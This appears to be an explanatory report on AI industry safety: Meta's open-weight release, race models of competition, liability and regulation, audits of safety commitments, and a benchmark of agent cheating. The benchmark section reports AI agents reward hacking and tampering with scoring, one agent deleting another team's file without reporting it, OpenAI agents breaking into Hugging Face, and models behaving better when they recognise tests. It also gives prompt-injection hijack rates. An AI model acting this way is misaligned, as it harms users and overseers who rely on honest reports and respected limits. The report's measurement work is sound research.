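Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta considers it less capable than Muse Wonder.

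Safety could explain this pattern, since a cautious company would publish its weaker models and hold back the best. Money could also explain it, since a company that sells its best model loses little by giving away the one it has just replaced. Meta published Spark Open three days after launching Wonder. Fear of misuse does not explain Meta's release of the first Muse Spark well. In April, Meta let outside developers use the model only in a private preview for selected partners, which Fortune (2026) called more proprietary than competitors' paid models. Yet Meta was already running the same model in its own app and planned to add it within weeks to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where billions of people could use it.

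Meta also had commercial reasons to return to openness. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and wanted a political argument for government support. Zuckerberg asked Washington to remove hurdles to American open models. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he published this appeal days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

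Meta added some safeguards. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model met the company's release thresholds and had extra safety training because its weights would be public. That training came after the main training, so it is the kind of guardrail that users can most easily remove.

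### Is openness a safety policy?

Zuckerberg makes the best case for openness in the August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everybody, because people want different things, so safety has to come from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix the flaws in their own systems. He points out that Hugging Face relied on open models when it responded to its break-in.

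Recent events support part of this argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and ran on models it had never published, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent accidents. Open models also protect the public if the owners of closed ones turn out to be untrustworthy, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have each considered a competitor untrustworthy. Moonshot adds that open models help people check old software that professionals rarely look at.

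The lawyer example is a poor comparison because both sides in court get their lawyers at the same time and argue under a judge. An attacker needs only one unpatched hospital, while defenders have to patch all of them, which takes months even when the patch is free. Defense is harder in biology, where the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine, which takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. Zuckerberg replies that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. That record is somewhat reassuring, but making those compounds took expertise that AI may soon supply.

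Mistakes are also permanent, since nobody can recall a published model. AISI calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder. Open models trailed closed ones on hacking tasks by six to ten months through most of 2025, but the gap had shrunk to four to seven months by July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. A company that restricts a model's release can therefore delay misuse only until other companies release open models with similar abilities. Lawfare interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, as a sign that the alliance no longer thinks anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users.

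Openness is a good way to prevent a monopoly but a poor way to prevent misuse. Its overall value depends mostly on whether defenders gain more than attackers from equal access, and how soon. In hacking, defenders may well gain more eventually, once AI has repaired most of the world's software. We have much less reason to expect this for biological weapons, so a developer could sensibly publish a model that is good at hacking and withhold one that is good at designing biological viruses.

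Zuckerberg doesn't really propose equal access either. His argument relies on the police and the military having more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He also wants labs to give governments unfinished versions of new models so they can repair critical systems before the public gets the models. That would give defenders a head start, which was also Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos.

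## Models of competition: what happens to safety when another company enters

Founders often argue that adding a careful company makes AI safer, but critics answer that the extra competition makes every company less careful. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated competition between developers among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. These ratings are opinions and don't explain how competition would cause harm. Simple mathematical models can, and their assumptions are explicit enough to compare with how AI companies behave.

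### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

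| Outcome | What a team gets |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI is safe | 1 − e |
| Disaster, whoever causes it | 0 |

The paper calls e "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company could have a high e without disliking its rivals if losing would bankrupt it.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival has two options:

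- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the rival then gets 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To make up for its lower capability it has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, so it expects just under s − d.

The rival gains nothing by overtaking if s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, or total safety if d/e is more than 1.

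With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If a new company enters halfway between the leader and its rival, the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The entrant doesn't have to win or be especially reckless to have this effect. If the lead is 0.2 but the rival has e = 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5.

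The e in this formula is the rival's, because the calculation compares only the rival's options. This is hard to see in the paper because every team has the same e. A leader that would be glad to see anyone build safe AI still has to cut its safety to 0.2 if its rival has e = 1. This is a problem for the argument for taking part, since the leader's good intentions don't make the winner of a close race any safer. A bigger lead does make the winner safer, so in this model a careful company helps if it pulls far ahead but does harm if it draws level.

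The leader could also make a public, irrevocable commitment to a safety level. If it chose total safety, with d = 0.2 and e = 1, its rival would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8 and would have no reason to cut safety further. The leader would lose, but the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to about 20%. This result isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's rules.

However, the leader's promise to pause works only if there is a single rival. If a third company is 0.1 behind the second, those two race each other once the leader steps back. The winner's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%, which is worse than if the leader had promised nothing. A promise to pause may therefore have made more sense when there were fewer companies.

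### More companies and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and µ. A higher µ means that ability matters more and cutting corners matters less. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
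|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three columns. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, a team in a large field will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by being careless. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the danger rises because the top two teams are usually closer in capability in a larger field.

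Adding teams can instead reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In the table, knowing more also makes the race more dangerous, because a team cuts safety when it learns that a rival is close behind. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found that this result depends on even the smallest lead deciding the race. If a lead only improves a team's chances, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. That assumption is closer to the AI industry, where several labs a few months apart all have customers.

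Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because each team relies on the others' precautions. The change is realistic, since the OpenAI research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released.

In most newer models, more companies mean more risk. In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A lab gets all the benefit of arriving early but considers only its own share of the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

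Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a certain number of firms, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda said in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that they do this "because other firms are racing." A company would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. A founder can therefore sincerely warn about AI while building it and asking for rules that bind everyone.

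### How an entrant benefits from less scrutiny

In these races, every company faces the same penalty for being unsafe. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines what happens when an established company has more reputation to lose than a newcomer.

In the model, an established company and a new one each train a linear regression, a simple statistical method that improves with more data roughly as language models do. The most useful answers and the safest answers partly conflict. Each company labels some of its training data with useful answers and the rest with safe ones, trying to get the best performance it can without causing a scandal. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Users choose the company whose model performs best.

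Labeling data for safety leaves the established company with a shortfall in performance that more data can't remove. The shortfall is proportional to the square of the share of data labeled for safety, so raising that share from 10% to 20% makes it four times as large. A newcomer with no safety standard to meet can label all its data for usefulness, and it catches up once it has enough data to bring its own error below the shortfall. That amount is limited even if the established company has unlimited data. At the rate of improvement researchers have measured for language models, the same increase from 10% to 20% cuts the data the newcomer needs roughly sixtyfold.

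The newcomer also has an advantage when the established company's data is limited, as long as that company has enough data to begin with. Over one range, if the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only about 8 times as much to keep up. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs hardly any more data, even as the established company collects more. A newcomer that has to meet a safety standard can still catch up if its standard is looser than the established company's, but it needs more and more data as the two standards get closer.

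Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that watching large companies more closely makes the market more competitive but reduces safety. Their main assumption is that large companies face more scrutiny than new ones. Google's experience fits this, since it held back its chatbots partly to protect its reputation while Character.AI launched one. xAI also entered with weak guardrails, but it fits the assumption less well because Elon Musk's ownership drew attention to it.

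The model probably exaggerates the newcomer's advantage. A frontier lab needs billions of dollars' worth of chips as well as data. Safety measures can also reduce performance less than the model assumes. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, are separate from Claude, so their main drawbacks are that they use extra computing power and block some harmless requests. The newcomer needs more data when safety conflicts less with usefulness.

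### When customers pay for safety

In both models, caution only makes a company less competitive, but some customers want a careful model. If the extra money they pay offsets half of a lab's competitive disadvantage from caution, its score becomes c − 0.5s. This doubles the safety limit, so a lead of 0.2 with e = 1 allows a safety level of 0.4. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, such customers bring the safest and most useful answers closer together. This protects the established company, because a careless newcomer has less to offer.

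Customers pay mainly for protection against harm to themselves. Suppose a bank's AI model has a 2% chance each year of making a mistake that costs the bank $10 million. The bank should be willing to pay up to an extra $200,000 a year for a model that never makes that mistake. Now suppose the bank's use of the model also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected cost is $1 million a year, five times as much, but nearly all of it falls on other people, so the bank has almost no reason to pay to prevent it.

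Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also argues that markets give companies a reason to prevent accidents that harm their customers, but not enough reason to prevent catastrophes that harm everyone else. A lab can therefore earn a good reputation with businesses by making its models honest and reliable, while spending too little on preventing a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

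Some consumers prefer a less careful product. ChatGPT's trial users liked the version that flattered them, and downloads of Grok rose during the scandal over sexualized images. In such markets, caution sets a company back further than Armstrong and colleagues assume, so the leader must be less careful to stay ahead.

### Liability and companies with little to lose

In the race model a company that causes a disaster loses no more than its rivals do. The law can change this by making it pay damages. If the damages are L, measured on the same scale as the prize of 1, the leader's limit becomes:

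s = (L + d(1 + L)) / (L + e)

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, liability for damages half as large as the prize raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.53, because it makes overtaking by cutting corners riskier for the rival.

This works only if the rival can pay. A startup with few assets has an L close to zero however much a court awards, and Character.AI went bankrupt while Kentucky's lawsuit against it was pending. Trout proposes making the largest developers buy insurance against catastrophes, so that an insurer has a reason to check their precautions. He works for a company that insures AI and might profit from such a rule, but the problem he describes is real.

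A company fighting for survival is also likely to have a high e, since it gains little from a competitor's success. Raising the rival's e from 0.4 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.2. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified AI race tended more strongly to choose unsafe development. A game can't reproduce the pressure of running out of money, but the result suggests that a struggling lab deserves more scrutiny than its small market share would attract.

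Even well-designed liability may not stop companies from releasing products too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a monopolist has the right incentives if it pays for a share of the harm equal to its share of the benefit. For example, if customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a third of the harm. But when two companies compete, each may still release too early in order to win customers from the other.

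### Legal minimums and voluntary pledges

A legal minimum for safety works better in the race model, because rivals can't go below it. With a minimum of 0.6 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose 0.8 without risking a loss. An entrant that halves the lead still lowers the leader's safety, but from 0.8 to 0.7 rather than from 0.2 to 0.1, as it would without the minimum.

The effect of a safety law depends on which companies it covers. Some proposals, including California's SB 1047, applied only to companies that spend the most on training. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, such a law makes entry easier and leaves the newcomers less safe. If the law holds every company to the same standard, newcomers lose their advantage, and no finite amount of data lets them catch up with a company that has unlimited data. Established labs can therefore benefit from the regulation they ask for,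 as critics say, but that doesn't make the regulation bad for safety.

The current American arrangement is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In his model, if every lab raised the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also race harder. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4%.

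Restraint by one lab reduces risk less than a rule that binds every lab. In Gan's model of three labs, if one slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the others slow down only partly. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that competitors will slow down in response, provided they believe the commitment. Competitors had little reason to rely on Anthropic's original pause promise, because it had an exception for careless competitors and the company later withdrew the promise.

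### Races that don't end

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, but AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. In the model, AI becomes dangerous when its capabilities get ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research, because it has too much to lose. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

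This makes competition look less bleak, since two selfish companies can restrain themselves without a law, but only if they recognize the danger. Founders who think the risk of catastrophe is small will race, and if they are wrong, their commercial interests won't lead them to slow down in time.

Repeated releases also give companies a reason to wait. Choi and colleagues found that a company may delay its launch to learn from a competitor's whether a similar product is safe. If withdrawing a faulty product removes the danger, companies may even launch too few products early. Companies can withdraw a chatbot, but they can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

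A careless entrant's advantage may not last either. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether a newcomer survives in the long run, and one that succeeds becomes a large company that the public and regulators watch. Character.AI, for example, added most of its protections for teenagers after it had become popular and families had sued. Becoming more cautious later does not help users who have already been harmed.

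In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly, because a company that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its competitor responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite about information, but Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to today's labs, which have stronger models internally than the ones they release. Outside evaluators with access to the unreleased models could help, as long as competitors learn enough from the evaluators to know that nobody is secretly speeding up.

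## Measuring promises against conduct across companies

Most models of competition predict that rivalry makes AI companies less careful. If these models are right, companies should keep the promises that are easy to keep and neglect or loosen those that slow them down. Since 2025, several research groups have checked many companies' promises at once, and in December 2026 a testing firm began publishing how often each company's AI agents cheat. The results partly fit this prediction.

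### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

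The commitments were vague, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions across the companies and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

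OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had not signed, so the study does not cover them.

The companies did best on labeling AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of them didn't make such models, and many of these got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

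Some of the detailed results fit the idea that companies keep easy promises first. All 16 reported what their models could do, and such reports also advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot startup, showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real power. OpenAI failed on that question despite having the highest overall score.

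A company can score zero for security and still protect its models. Companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments, and describing their defenses in detail could help a thief, so the scores may understate what companies do. The scores can also overstate it, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

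The scores also don't show that the promises changed what companies did, since a company may already have been doing what it promised. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. The White House accord of September 2026 improves on this by calling for an outside auditor, but it still has no penalties.

### Grading frameworks and companies

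Safety frameworks are usually more specific than the White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

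Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry, so it is fairer to compare AI companies with what the industry has already promised. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Keeping all those commitments together might be harder than keeping each one separately, but it would be hard to argue that any one of them is impossible when another company has already made it.

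The difference was largest for governance, where a company matching the best would score 75% and the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Unless a company defines that limit, outsiders can't tell whether a release exceeds it.

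Scoring companies on their documents can make their conduct look better or worse than it is. OpenAI pledged computing power for safety research but reportedly never kept the pledge. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview although its framework did not require it to. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic earned its 34% for a policy that it replaced in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, grades companies on a wider range of evidence. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points (a C+), on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both Cs), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

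All nine companies received passing grades for sharing information, and the best was a B+. Six failed on existential safety, the area closest to the founders' warnings about extinction, and the best grade there was a D+. Some difference is expected because publishing information is much easier than showing that a company can control a superintelligence, but several of these companies say they are trying to build one.

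Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Meta still rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The institute campaigns for more caution, so its harsh grades are unsurprising and less useful than its ranking of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places in both the index and the White House study. But both assessments rely partly on what companies publish about themselves, so the agreement may show only that these three publish more than the others.

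### How often companies announce their changes

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies tell readers about these changes.

Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, and traced 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement that the company will do something, whether it uses "must" or only "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of these things:

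- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how firmly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what must happen as a result

Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu classed a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. The change was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not how it had changed, and silent if the account mentioned neither.

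xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs. These contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. Zhu calculates two rates from these numbers:

- The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent: (134 + 118) / 392 = 64%.
- The lenient rate counts only changes the account doesn't mention: 118 / 392 = 30%.

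The difference, 64% minus 30%, is the 34% of material changes that companies only partly announced. They fully announced the remaining 36%.

| Company | Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic | 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI | Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
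| Google DeepMind | 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta | 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft | First version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI | Four revisions | 88 | No account | No account |

Leaving xAI out makes the industry look better. If xAI's 88 changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The company later replaced this with "historical rates", which is much harder to check, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version of its framework made outside evaluation discretionary, and its list of twelve changes omitted this.

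Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 of its policy left out 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, copies of the document with every edit marked. It published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

However, Zhu's rates give every change the same weight. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic omitted many details but did announce the most important change, the end of its promise to pause.

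### Weaker promises and quieter changes

Across all 12 pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations.

The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up only 48% of all material changes. Meta alone made 57 of the additions, and a new promise doesn't necessarily make up for weakening an old one. But companies were adding promises while they loosened existing ones, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that frameworks became 75% weaker.

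Companies were also less open about the weakenings. By the strict rate, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). If direction made no difference, an association this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs that had an account, all except Anthropic's change from version 1.0 to 2.0.

Some changes go unmentioned because the people who write a list of changes tend to summarize a revision by theme and miss many of the individual edits. But that would make them miss strengthenings about as often as weakenings, and they leave out weakenings more often. Zhu thinks this difference fits an older idea from the study of organizations, that organizations display the rules that make them look good and talk less about loosening them. Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose, since the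 writers may just be proud of the new measures.

The study's main weakness is that no human other than Zhu classified the changes. A Claude model classified them first, Claude models checked the classifications, and Zhu settled the disagreements. Zhu had also written the classification rules and had a hypothesis to test. Using Claude is a little awkward because Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, although Anthropic's results are not unusually good.

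The AI coders agreed closely on which changes were material but less closely on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The strict rate depends on that distinction, so it is less reliable than the lenient one. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments and produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample. Differences of that size would not overturn the main finding.

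The way of counting matters more, because if a framework splits one promise into three sentences, a single unannounced change can count three times. When Zhu counted changed sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made a similar measurement for other industries' safety standards, so it is also unclear whether AI companies leave unusually many revisions unannounced.

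### How often AI agents cheat

A good framework doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model. On December 1, 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that compares models directly. It has 17 tests, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to make it look as if it has done a task properly. OpenAI's agents were largely trying to do this when they broke into Hugging Face.

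*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

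Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheated and averages it over the scenarios. It keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
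| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. xAI's poor result also fits its failing grade in the safety index and its small safety team. So far, a company's reputation for safety seems to be a reasonable guide.

Google's results don't fit this pattern. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, almost eight times as often. Neon belongs to a newer generation, so Google may have improved its training, and it may also put more work into its more expensive models than into the Flash line. Anthropic's Opus 5 also cheated more than three times as often as its Opus 5.5. A company's general stance on safety therefore doesn't settle how a particular model will behave.

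Small differences between models mean little. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model might be almost as bad as Neon or nearly as good as Astra. The difference between Google's best and worst results is far too large for such error to explain.

The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. Another of Gray Swan's tests covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that two other Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, did best, with attackers taking control 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 64.7% of the time. Moonshot had reduced that model's ability to hack other people's systems, but the model was still easy to hijack.

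Even Astra would cheat on about 8,000 tasks a day if customers gave it a million a day and real work resembled the test. Its rate in real work could also be higher, because models increasingly recognize tests and may behave better in them.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead uses an AI monitor, which reads the full record of a model's reasoning and actions during a test and marks any step that goes beyond the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. The monitor can miss some cheating, so the institute treats its results as minimum estimates.

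Gray Swan may have a conflict of interest because it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. Its results are still more independent than developers' tests of their own models, which provide most of the public data on AI safety.

### Motives, unreleased models and avoided harms

A low rate of cheating doesn't show why a company reduced it. Businesses want agents that actually do the work, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to reduce cheating even if they didn't fear losing control of AI. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also had to repair its reputation. A safety framework doesn't show a company's motive either, because a company may write one out of concern, to satisfy regulators or to reassure customers.

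Comparisons of released models also leave out some of the most important decisions. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is strong evidence of caution, but it doesn't count in a ranking of models that people can use. Such a ranking would also have left out the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and it can't include Safe Superintelligence, which has no released model to test.

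Harms that a company prevented are even harder to count. Anthropic can count the requests its bioweapons filters block, but most of those requests may come from students, biologists or people testing the filters. One of them might have led to a catastrophe, or none might have. If no attack happens, that could be because the filters worked or because nobody capable was trying. A company with weak filters can also go years without an attack, so the absence of attacks alone doesn't show which company was careful.

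### What the law requires when a framework changes

Legislators can require companies to disclose changes to their promises, though they can't make them reveal their motives. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

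The European Union sets out its rules in a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign must assess their frameworks at least once every 12 months and give each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

Neither set of rules requires a company to list each commitment it has changed. Suppose a lab used to promise outside testing for every new model and now promises it only for the largest ones. By Zhu's reading, the lab could meet its duty with a general statement that experience had led it to make its testing requirements more flexible. Readers would know the reason for the change but would have to compare the old and new documents to learn that the promise no longer covered smaller models.

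Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This should take little work, because the people revising a framework already have both versions. Anthropic's redlines come close to such a list. Zhu checked the redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which the accompanying written summaries did not fully announce. But a redline also marks trivial edits, and it doesn't indicate whether a change weakens a promise.

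Readers also need the old versions to check what changed. Anthropic's separate compliance framework lists the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site where it published them, so outsiders can't check the list. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies changed a file's text without giving the file a new version number, although only two of those changes were material.

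California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small for the largest labs. Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking promises but lets them choose what to promise.

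It is too early to tell whether companies are responding that way. Among the pairs with an account, weakenings made up 83% of the changes to existing commitments in the three revisions before California's law took effect and 73% in the five since. The strict rate of silence rose from 60% to 67%. With so few revisions, neither difference is strong evidence, but there is no sign yet that the duty to justify changes has made companies more open about them.
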